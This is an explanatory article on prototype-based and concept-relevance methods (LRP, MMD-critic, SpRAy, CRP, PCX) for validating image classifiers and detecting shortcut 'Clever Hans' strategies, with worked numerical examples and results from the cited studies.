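# Prototype-based explanations for checking image classifiers

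## What prototype explanations are and what it means to validate a prediction

A prototype explanation accounts for an image classifier's output by comparing the image with something typical: a representative photograph, a patch of a training photograph, or the usual pattern of reasons behind a class. It is a form of explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Some classifiers make the comparison as part of their decision. Post-hoc methods instead explain a trained classifier without changing it.

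People want explanations of classifiers because accuracy figures don't show why a classifier chose a label. A classifier can label a photograph correctly for a reason that will fail on the next one, and neither the label nor its confidence score reveals this. Explaining by typical examples also seems to come naturally to people. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked participants to explain a classifier's mistakes by editing the misclassified images, which were handwritten digits and doodles. Many algorithms for this task look for the smallest edit that changes the label. The participants made larger edits, which brought the images closer to prototypes of the intended class. This is evidence about which explanations people find natural, but it doesn't show whether such explanations are true of the classifier.

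### From pixels to class scores

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. Their input is a grid of pixels, typically 224 by 224, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or about 150,000 numbers in all. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the outputs match the labels of the training images as closely as possible. The training images usually come from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Its standard benchmark version has 1,000 classes, from fish and dog breeds to cartons and safes.

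A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the grid. This produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly one visual pattern is present at each position. Later layers have hundreds of channels, so their output is a block of numbers with a width, a height and a depth. Researchers call these internal values latent features, and they call the space of all values the features can take at a given layer the latent space. The final layer combines the latent features into one number per class, the class score. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

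### Activation and relevance

The activation of a channel is how strongly its pattern is present in an image. Its relevance is how much it contributed to the score of a particular class. The two can differ widely. Suppose a network has two channels before its output, one for round buttons and one for the rectangular keys of a keyboard, and a photograph produces activations of 4 and 5, respectively. Each channel's relevance to a class is its activation times the gradient of the class score, which is the amount the score rises when the activation rises by one.

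| Class | Round buttons | Keyboard keys | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 × (−1) = −5 | 7 |
| Laptop | 4 × (−2) = −8 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 2 |

The prediction is "remote control". The keyboard channel is the more active of the two, but it counts against that class. Relevance, unlike activation, depends on the class being explained.

Something very similar happens in real networks. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined four channels of VGG-16, a widely used network with thirteen convolutional layers. All four channels activated on buttons or keys. For photographs of remote controls, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For laptops, the signs were almost reversed. The fourth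 channel activated on both kinds of photograph and contributed almost nothing to either class, though it was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Judged by activation alone, the four channels would have looked like duplicates.

Activation times gradient accounts for a score exactly when the score is a weighted sum, as in the table. A real network has many non-linear layers between the pixels and the score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score through these layers one at a time. The calculation starts from the score of the class, here 7 for "remote control", and divides it among the channels of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, which gives 12 and −5. It then divides each of these amounts in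 the same way. If the activation of 4 for round buttons came from a circular edge that contributed 3 and a dark centre that contributed 1, the edge receives three quarters of the 12, or 9, and the dark centre receives 3. A feature that fed several channels receives a share from each. The procedure repeats down to the pixels, and the total at every layer remains 7, which Bach and colleagues describe as a conservation law.

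*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that a basic version of LRP is an ordinary gradient calculation, except that it uses the ratio of output to input at each non-linear function instead of the slope. For the function that replaces negative values with zero, the ratio and the slope are equal, so the two methods agree in networks that use only this function.

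Bach and colleagues pointed out that conservation alone does not make the result meaningful. They described a rule that divides the score according to the absolute size of each contribution. For the remote control, this rule would assign about 4.9 to the round buttons and 2.1 to the keyboard keys. The shares still add up to 7, but evidence against the class now appears as evidence for it.

### Heatmaps, concepts and shortcuts

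A heatmap overlays an image with colours that show each pixel's relevance, commonly red for evidence in favour of the class and blue for evidence against it. It shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, whose heatmap was brightest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap didn't show whether colour or shape mattered there, or how the head compared with the plumage. When they separated the relevance by channel, they found that the dotted texture of the bird's body mattered most.

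Separating relevance by channel links it to concepts. A concept is what a latent feature responds to, such as feathers, fur or blur, and much of the work on prototypes treats each channel as one concept. To find out what a channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it had the highest relevance for a class. When they did this for dogs, one VGG-16 channel yielded patches of fur. However, "fur" is a person's interpretation of those patches, and several channels may share what a person would consider a single concept. A prediction's concept relevance vector lists the relevance of every channel in a layer.

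Vectors for the same class can be dissimilar. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of flamingos photographed from different distances and angles, to which a network gives the same label using different mixtures of concepts. Each distinct pattern of concepts is a sub-strategy.

Some patterns of reasons rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Relying on a shortcut is also called a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. In one ImageNet photograph of a safe, Achtibat and colleagues found the relevance concentrated on a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. The channels behind this relevance detected the white strokes of written characters. One of them was also relevant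 for whistles, mops and can openers, because training photographs of those objects carried similar watermarks. Yet the same channel helped to identify pumas by their whiskers and spiderwebs by their threads. Whether a concept is a shortcut therefore depends on the class, and deleting the channel would also remove valid evidence.

### Three things called a prototype

The word "prototype" has three meanings in this literature, and what a match implies depends on which of them is in play.

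In the oldest and simplest sense, a prototype is a whole image that represents many others. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, describe a 2018 classifier of handwritten digits that learned its prototypes as points in latent space and used a decoder to turn them into full-sized pictures. The pictures were not guaranteed to look like plausible digits. Other methods avoid this problem by choosing actual images from the data. A match then means that the input resembles the chosen image according to the method's similarity measure.

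A part prototype is a stored feature vector that covers a single position of the latent grid, with one number for each channel. It appears to users as a patch of a training image. A match means that some position in the input has features close to the stored ones, and this similarity counts as evidence for a class. The best-known model that uses part prototypes is ProtoPNet, a bird classifier. Much of the work on part prototypes uses CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with about 30 training images for each. The terminology is loose. For example, *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such classifiers, distinguishes prototypes of whole objects from prototypes of parts in a footnote and then calls both "prototypes" for brevity.

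A prototypical strategy is a typical pattern of concept relevances for a class. Dreyer and colleagues introduced it in Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a post-hoc method that compares one prediction with the usual reasons for predicting its class. The prototype is a list of numbers, and PCX illustrates it with the nearest training image. A match means that the network used its channels in roughly the usual proportions, but the input may look quite unlike the illustration.

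### Choosing representative images with MMD-critic

Selecting whole images that represent a dataset is a problem with a precise formulation. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed a method called MMD-critic, after the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two collections of points are. It relies on a kernel, a function *k* that scores the similarity of two images. The common choice gives 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a dataset of *n* images *x* and a selection of *m* prototypes *z*, the squared discrepancy is

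$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m}k(z_i,z_j)$$

The sum over pairs of data images is the same for every selection of prototypes. The middle term lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes lie close to many data images. The last term raises it when the prototypes lie close to one another, which discourages near-duplicates.

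Trying every possible selection would take far too long, so a greedy search repeatedly adds whichever image lowers the discrepancy most and never removes one. For example, suppose ten photographs of a dog breed show six seated dogs, three running dogs and one dog in a costume, and the kernel is 1 within each group and 0 between groups. The search picks a seated dog first, which leaves a discrepancy of 0.26. Adding a running dog lowers it to 0.06. The third choice is another seated dog, because all prototypes carry equal weight and seated dogs are twice as common as running ones. This lowers the discrepancy to about 0.016. (A later algorithm, ProtoDash, learns a weight for each prototype instead, as the comparison in *SPOT* (2021) shows.) Kim and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions on the kernel, the greedy search achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible value of the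 objective. The conditions require different images to have very low similarity. The toy example doesn't meet them, but the greedy choice is still the best one there.

The costumed dog has no prototype. Someone who saw only the three selected photographs would conclude that dogs of this breed sit or run and never wear clothes. Kim and colleagues therefore show "criticisms" next to the prototypes, meaning images that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, they compute for each image

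$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x,z_j)$$

which is its average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A value far from zero in either direction marks a region where the selection misrepresents the data. In the example the values are about −0.07 for seated dogs, −0.03 for running dogs and 0.1 for the costumed one, which becomes the criticism. An additional term in the objective favours criticisms that differ from one another. On real ImageNet photographs of two dog breeds, the method did pick out dogs in costumes, as well as dogs in motion and a black-and-white picture. Which images count as criticisms depends on how many prototypes the user asks for, and no rule fixes that number.

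Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people assigned new images to one of six related groups of animals. Participants were correct 87.5 per cent of the time when shown prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone and 55 per cent with randomly chosen examples. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, wrote that only three or four people took part. That is too few to establish that criticisms helped.

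How much MMD-critic's prototypes show about a classifier depends on how similarity between images is measured. If the kernel compares raw pixels, the classifier plays no part and the prototypes summarise the dataset. Kim and colleagues described each dog photograph by 2,048 latent features from a trained network, and DEEL's software implementation, *MMDCritic*, lets users run the search in the latent space of the classifier they want to examine. The prototypes then reflect which images that classifier represents as similar. Because they are still based on activations, they reflect what is present in an image but do not show what counted towards the class.

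### Three questions about a prediction

To validate a prediction is to find grounds for relying on it beyond the label and the stated confidence. This involves three separate questions.

**Is the explanation faithful to the model?** An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drives the model's output. In the standard test, called deletion, researchers set the features that the explanation ranks highest to zero, one after another, and record how far the class score falls. A steep early fall suggests that the ranking is right. Achtibat and colleagues applied deletion to the photograph of the safe, switching off the twenty channels most relevant to the watermark. The watermark had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe by other features. Deletion can thus show whether a feature was necessary for a prediction or only contributed to it. Its weakness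 is that setting channels to zero may put the network in a state that no real photograph would produce.

Judging whether the reason for a prediction is usual for its class requires a record of how the network reached the same label on many other images. A prediction is an outlier if its concept relevances are unlikely under the usual strategies for that class. It may still be correct, as with an ordinary animal in a rare pose. The common measure of how well a method detects outliers is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the alarm threshold varies. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent, and perfect separation gives 100 per cent.

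Whether the usual reason for a prediction is a good one depends on what the label means, which can't be computed from the network. Dreyer and colleagues found that the most characteristic concept for the ImageNet class "carton" was a Chinese watermark. A new photograph with the same watermark could match the prototypical strategy closely, and the relevances could be perfectly faithful, even though the prediction rested on something unrelated to cartons. A person therefore has to look at the usual strategy and decide whether it is acceptable. Dreyer and colleagues argue that this saves labour, because a person can examine a few strategies per class once and the computer can assign later predictions to them. But if the person approves a bad strategy, every later prediction that matches it will be approved too.

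## Grouping heatmaps to find why a classifier recognised horses

People have to find a classifier's usual strategies before they can approve or reject them, and reading heatmaps one at a time is slow. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed the first systematic search for these strategies, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image of a class and sorts the heatmaps into groups, so a person can examine a few groups instead of hundreds of images.

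The main example compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns of light and dark in several regions of the image and gives each region its own weights. The two did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks photographs with horses above those without, was 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

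The network's heatmaps placed relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often concentrated it on a small line of text in the bottom left corner that identified the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, and most of those came from a single website about horses. Researchers had already found the tag by inspecting heatmaps by hand, so they could use the horse class to test whether SpRAy would find it too.

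### From heatmaps to groups

SpRAy begins with an LRP heatmap for each photograph of the class and shrinks each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid by summing the relevance within each cell. This makes photographs of different shapes comparable and speeds up the calculation. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained similar groups with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

The next step turns the heatmaps into a graph. Each heatmap is a point, with links to the few heatmaps most similar to it. The number of these neighbours is roughly the logarithm of the number of images, or about six for 400 images. A matrix *W* records the links, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 for any other pair. A second matrix, *D*, lists how many links each heatmap has. Their difference, *L* = *D* − *W*, is the graph Laplacian. If each heatmap *i* receives a number *x<sub>i</sub>*, then

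$$x^{\top}Lx=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

This sum is small when linked heatmaps receive similar numbers. The eigenvalues of *L*, in increasing order, are the smallest values the sum can take when each new assignment of numbers must be independent of the earlier ones and have the same fixed overall size. If the graph consists of separate pieces, giving every heatmap in a piece the same number makes the sum zero. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of pieces.

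Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, and each heatmap is linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues of *L* are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Real groups are rarely this separate. Adding one link between the two groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of *L*, which makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes with different numbers of images. An ordinary clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group.

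### Four groups of horse photographs

For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues for the horse class had clear gaps after the third and fourth, and SpRAy sorted the heatmaps into four groups. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one group, and on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport in another. In the remaining two, it lay on the source tag, with tall photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. A person would count these two as a single sub-strategy. SpRAy probably separated them because fitting tall and wide photographs to the same square grid puts the tag in different cells.

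When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on the photographs and on the network's heatmaps, the eigenvalues indicated only one group each time. The tag was in the photographs in all three analyses, but it produced separate groups only where a classifier gave it a lot of relevance.

The groups do not show whether a classifier's reason for recognising a horse is a sound one. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those created by how a dataset was collected. The tag's correlation with horses was created by the collection. The correlation with hurdles is closer to the kind that exists in the world, since hurdles often do stand near horses. A classifier that relied on hurdles might go on working for some time outside the benchmark, but it would fail on images of human runners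 in a hurdle race.

### Removing the tag and pasting it onto a car

To test whether the tag mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier's horse score fell below the detection threshold, and the relevance in the corner of the heatmap disappeared while the rest stayed the same. The network's prediction hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but it detected one after they pasted the tag into the picture.

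Editing the tag gives stronger evidence than grouping the heatmaps, because it keeps everything else in the picture fixed. A group shows that many heatmaps are alike, but the heatmaps might be unfaithful to the classifier, and photographs with the same tag may have other things in common, especially if they come from one website. Removing the tag showed that one correct prediction depended on it, and pasting it into a picture without a horse showed that it could lead the classifier to predict "horse". The meadow may have helped, so the tag might not be enough on other backgrounds. A few edited pictures also don't give the average size of the effect, although the Fisher vector classifier did find a considerably larger share of tagged horses than untagged ones.

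Comparing such shares without editing the photographs can wrongly suggest that a classifier relied on the hurdles. Both classifiers found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps showed relevance on the horse and the rider's knees. Many of these horses were jumping towards the camera, which gave them a tall, narrow outline, and Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the hurdle was not the reason for the network's predictions. Removing the hurdles from the photographs would have tested this directly.

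Lapuschkin and colleagues also used SpRAy to find a previously unnoticed shortcut in the network. Before training, they had made every photograph square by repeating the pixels at its borders. For aeroplanes in a clear sky, this often produced smooth blue bands. One group of aeroplane heatmaps had its relevance along the top and bottom edges, where these bands were. They then filled the added areas in other ways and averaged the effect over all the aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most and plain sky blue the least. On photographs without aeroplanes, a plain band of a suitable colour raised the score. Because the test covered whole sets of images, it is stronger evidence of the network's general behaviour than the sports car example is of the Fisher vector classifier's.

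### Shortcuts with no fixed place

The tag and the blue bands were easy to group because they were always in roughly the same place. If a watermark appears in the top left of one photograph and the bottom right of another, the two heatmaps have no bright cells in common, so SpRAy has no basis for grouping them. A colour cast over the whole image is a different problem, because its relevance falls on the same pixels as the object's. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) add in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss a classifier's sensitivity to an object's size or position, and that they cannot highlight the absence of a feature.

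One remedy is to group relevances from inside the network instead of from the pixels. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, did this for ImageNet. Simple shortcuts separated best at the pixels. For example, many "laptop" photographs showed the same digitally drawn laptop from the same angle, with different patterns on its lid. For "swimming trunks", the groups separated best in a hidden layer, and one group showed bare male torsos. PCX later extended this approach by grouping concept relevances.

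To decide which of the 1,000 classes to look at, Anders and colleagues scored each class by how far apart its groups were compared with the spread within each group. They inspected 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. A very high score was a strong sign of a shortcut. Further down the ranking, the scores were of little use, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had shortcuts. The score also doesn't indicate which group is the problem. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were good photographs of swimming trunks, and the problem group, the torsos, came third.

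In one of their experiments, they trained classifiers of handwritten digits after colouring a fifth of the images of one digit. When that digit was 8, the classifier often mistook other digits in the same colour for an 8, but the grouping did not reveal the shortcut. In another experiment, images of garbage trucks with a watermark formed a clearly separate group with high relevance on the watermark, but adding the watermark to every test image hardly lowered the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy is a coarse measure, since a watermark can raise the score for "garbage truck" without making it the highest. Even so, the groups did not show how large a shortcut's effect was.

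### Shortcuts in models that learn without labels

Many classifiers now start from a model that has learned its latent features without class labels, for instance by matching images with their captions. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found shortcuts in several such models. They used BiLRP rather than SpRAy. BiLRP extends LRP to pairs of images and shows which features make a model represent the two as similar.

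Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, to build a classifier that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent, but on the more varied of their two sources of X-rays it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the scans without it. Using BiLRP, they found that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar because both had writing on them. CLIP, a general-purpose model, similarly relied on a logo in the corner of photographs of garbage trucks. When they put the logo on every image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent.

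Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a shortcut spread over the whole image. A simple detector of manufacturing defects compared each product photograph with photographs of flawless products. Its pixel heatmaps fell mostly on the defects, with some unexplained relevance in the background. The researchers divided the relevance by frequency, meaning how fine the detail was, and found that the background relevance came from very fine detail. When they switched to a smoother method of shrinking the photographs, which removes such detail, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

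These results matter for any method that picks prototypes by closeness in latent space. If a model places two X-rays close together because both have writing on them, the method can pick one as a prototype for the other.

### Attempts to repeat the search and correct the classifiers

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy and five correction methods under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the versions shown below, except for the follicles, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98 per cent of the images, leaving ten exceptions in each class. A classifier of light and dark squares reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on validation images with the same bias, but only 51.1 per cent on balanced test images, close to guessing.

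Most correction methods need to know which images contain the shortcut, and Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to find out. It worked well only for the squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. It worked less well than they had expected on photographs of faces, where every image had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy's groups marked as having a bold watermark had one. SpRAy also picked up patterns other than the shortcut. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that happened to occur in one class, and photographs of blond and non-blond people by background colour instead of gender.

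Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups for Delzer and Bender, so they had to draw the groups by eye on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They already knew which shortcut they were looking for, and doubted that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their results. The conditions were much less favourable than in the horse example, where a fifth of the photographs had the tag.

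They compared the corrected classifiers by average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each class with and without the shortcut. The table shows the two methods that did best overall. RR-ClArC, which builds on a method by Anders and colleagues, estimates the direction in latent space that corresponds to the shortcut and retrains the classifier to be less sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the object itself has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label.

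| Task | Shortcut | Labels from SpRAy | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light or dark square | Background brightness | Nearly all correct | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Watermark opacity | Poor for the rare cases | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Gender | None usable | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | Usable for one class only | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
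| Early or growing ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 63–97% correct, depending on the group | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine comparisons and needed no labels for the shortcut. However, both authors had helped develop it, and its teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. The teacher stood in for a human expert, so the results assume an expert who judges the edited images well. Choosing the best version of each corrected classifier was also unreliable, because most validation sets contained only two images from each rare group.

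Poor labels could make a correction harmful. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC reached 68.8 per cent, worse than the uncorrected classifier.

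## How PCX compares one prediction with the usual reasons for its class

SpRAy sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups, but it doesn't measure how well a new prediction fits them. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) provides such a measure. Dreyer and colleagues released the method in 2023 and presented it in June 2024 at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

The main example for PCX is a photograph that a network labels "flamingo". The concepts with the most relevance include feathers, water and the colour red. This list doesn't show whether the network usually relies this much on water when it recognises a flamingo. PCX compares the relevances with those for the flamingo photographs in the training data and shows which concepts received more or less than usual.

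### Seeing what a channel responds to

PCX relies on concept relevance propagation (CRP) for its pictures of concepts. Achtibat and colleagues developed CRP as an extension of LRP that follows one channel at a time. Like LRP, it first divides the class score among the channels of a chosen layer. It then sets the relevance of every channel except the selected one to zero and continues down to the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount that feature *i* contributed to channel *j*, and $z_j$ is the total of all such contributions, then *i* receives from *j* the relevance

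$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j$$

The mask $m_j$ is 1 for the selected channel and 0 for the others. Without the mask, this is the ordinary LRP rule.

In the earlier example of the remote control, the round buttons had a relevance of 12 and the keyboard keys had −5. Selecting the buttons produces a heatmap that totals 12, with 9 on the circular edge and 3 on the dark centre. Selecting the keys produces one that totals −5. Added together, the two heatmaps equal the ordinary LRP heatmap, which totals 7. CRP therefore divides the existing heatmap by concept and finds no new evidence.

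Running the same calculation between two hidden layers shows which simpler concepts a channel depends on. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a photograph of a bee eater, a brightly coloured bird. One relevant channel responded to animals on branches, and its relevance came from channels in a lower layer that responded to horizontal pieces of wood and to colourful feathers.

Achtibat and colleagues pair each concept heatmap with reference images for its channel. They choose the images where the channel was most relevant to a class, while the more common choice is the images that activate it most. Because relevance depends on the class, one channel can have different reference images for different classes. For the channels that responded to the watermark on the safe, the most active images suggested white strokes of any kind, but the most relevant images showed that the network used the channels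 for written characters. The software crops each reference image to the part that matters for the concept and darkens the rest.

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether these pictures help non-experts. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, and assigned 25 people to each of five explanation methods. With CRP heatmaps and reference images, participants detected the border's influence in 89.1 per cent of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6 per cent. With the next best method, Grad-CAM, which produces a single heatmap, participants did so in 74.9 and 52.6 per cent. However, participants rated the CRP explanations as the least clear. They also knew that they were looking for a border, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered it themselves.

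### From relevances to prototypes

To build prototypes, Dreyer and colleagues run LRP on the training images of a class and add up each channel's relevance over all positions in the image. They then divide every relevance by the sum of the absolute values, so that the entries can be read as shares:

$$\nu_c=\frac{R_c}{\sum_{c'}|R_{c'}|}$$

For the remote control, relevances of 12 and −5 become shares of 0.71 and −0.29. Relevances of 120 and −50 would give the same shares, even though the class score would be ten times higher. So PCX compares the proportions in which a network used its concepts and ignores the total amount of evidence.

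The next step fits a Gaussian mixture model to the concept relevance vectors of each class. A Gaussian describes a cloud of points that is densest at its mean and thins out in all directions, possibly faster in some than in others. A mixture describes the data as several such clouds. For class *k*, the density of a vector *ν* is

$$p^k(\nu)=\sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i^k,\Sigma_i^k)$$

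Here *λ* is the share of the data that belongs to a cloud, *μ* is its mean and *Σ* is its covariance matrix, which records how much each concept varies and which concepts vary together. The user chooses the number of clouds. The fitting algorithm starts from a rough grouping. It estimates how likely each training prediction is to belong to each cloud, recalculates the means, covariances and shares from these estimates, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

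The mean of each cloud is one prototypical strategy. *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*, a summary by PCX's developer, Fraunhofer HHI, gives the example of a network that distinguishes dogs from cats, where one prototype of the dog class might correspond to a breed. For flamingos, the training images closest to one mean show birds standing in water, while those closest to others show heads or groups of birds.

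### Comparing one flamingo with two prototypes

Suppose a flamingo class has two prototypes of equal weight, A for birds standing in water and B for close-ups of heads. The numbers below are invented and cover only three concepts. The figure after each "±" is the standard deviation, which indicates how much the concept's share typically varies among predictions of that kind.

| | Water | Feathers | Red |
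|---|---|---|---|
| New prediction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prototype A | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.30 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
| Prototype B | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.08 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |
| Difference from A | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Difference from B | +0.45 | −0.07 | −0.37 |

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far the prediction is from a prototype, taking into account how much each concept usually varies:

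$$d^2=(\nu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)$$

If the concepts vary independently, this amounts to dividing each difference by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. The total is 1.25² + (−0.33)² + (−1.5)², or about 3.9, for prototype A and 11.25² + (−0.88)² + (−3.7)², or about 141, for prototype B. Most of the distance from B comes from the water concept, which the model hardly ever uses for close-ups of heads.

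PCX assigns the prediction to the prototype under which it has the highest log-likelihood, the logarithm of the Gaussian density:

$$\log p_i^k(\nu)=-\tfrac12 d^2-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_i^k-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi$$

The middle term depends on the size of the cloud, and the last term depends only on the number of concepts *n*. The result is about 3.1 for prototype A and −65 for prototype B, so the prediction belongs with A. (The logarithm of a density can be positive because a density can be greater than one.) The log-likelihood under the whole class, with the two prototypes weighted equally, is about 2.5. A prediction at the mean of A would score 4.4.

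No fixed value separates ordinary predictions from outliers, but we can interpret the score by estimating how many ordinary predictions would do worse. If prototype A describes its predictions correctly, about 27 per cent of them lie further from its mean than this one, so the prediction is only mildly unusual. Dreyer and colleagues likewise found that the likelihood of their real flamingo was slightly lower than usual. They judge other predictions by comparing each one's likelihood with those of training images from the same class.

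The differences from the nearest prototype then show what was unusual about the prediction. Positive differences mark concepts the network overused, and negative ones mark concepts it underused. Here the network gave water more relevance than usual and red less. A plain list of the most relevant concepts would probably leave out red, whose share was 0.08. Fraunhofer HHI describes the ability to find such missing features as an advantage over many other methods.

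Dreyer and colleagues saw the same pattern in the real photograph and concluded that it had unusually much water and that the flamingo was less red than expected. The second conclusion doesn't quite follow, because each entry is a share of the total relevance. Suppose a typical prediction has relevances of 4 for water, 3 for feathers, 2 for red and 1 for everything else. If the relevance of water doubles to 8 and nothing else changes, the share of red falls from 0.20 to 0.14, so red seems underused even though its relevance is still 2. Checking the relevances before normalisation would show whether this had happened.

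Looking at one concept at a time can also miss unusual combinations. Suppose that among flamingos standing in water, red usually becomes less relevant as water becomes more relevant, with a correlation of −0.6. The new prediction's deviations fit this pattern, so its squared distance from prototype A falls from 3.9 to about 2.6. If the two relevances instead usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.6, the squared distance grows to about 9.6, even though the difference vector is the same. Dreyer and colleagues therefore suggest examining the terms of the distance that involve pairs of concepts.

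Dreyer and colleagues examined an outlier photograph of an ostrich behind a fence. The photograph and its nearest prototype both showed an ostrich's head and neck, but for the new photograph, the fence was highly relevant and concepts for the shape of the head were missing. Another outlier showed a stuffed bald eagle hanging in a room. The concepts for feathers were relevant as usual, but those for the yellow beak and natural surroundings were missing. Both labels were correct, but the ostrich prediction is more concerning because a fence is not evidence of an ostrich.

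### Testing whether relevances separate strategies

Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on three convolutional networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. They compared several ways of calculating the concept vectors, including LRP and plain activations. The table gives percentages on ImageNet, averaged over each network's layers, in the order VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet. Higher values are better in every row.

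| Measure | LRP, basic rule | LRP, rules for clearer heatmaps | Activation times gradient | Maximum activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 | 56.2 / 66.3 / 50.8 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 |
| Outlier AUC | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 65.6 / 73.3 / 68.2 | 70.4 / 78.3 / 72.9 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 |
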